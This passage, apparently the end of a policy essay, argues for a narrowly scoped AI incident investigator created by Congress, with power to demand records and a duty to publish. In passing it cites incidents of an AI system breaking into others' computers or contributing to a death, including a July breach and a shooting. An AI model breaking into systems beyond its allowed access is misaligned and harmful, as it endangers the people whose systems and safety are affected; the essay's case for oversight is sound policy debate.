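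On balance, the case for an investigator is good if its job is narrow. It could start with incidents in which an AI system breaks into someone else's computers or contributes to a death. That would cover the July breach and the Tumbler Ridge shooting without anyone having to define "loss of control." The investigator would need the power to demand records and a duty to publish. Congress would need to create it by law so that an administration couldn't simply dismiss its members mid-case.
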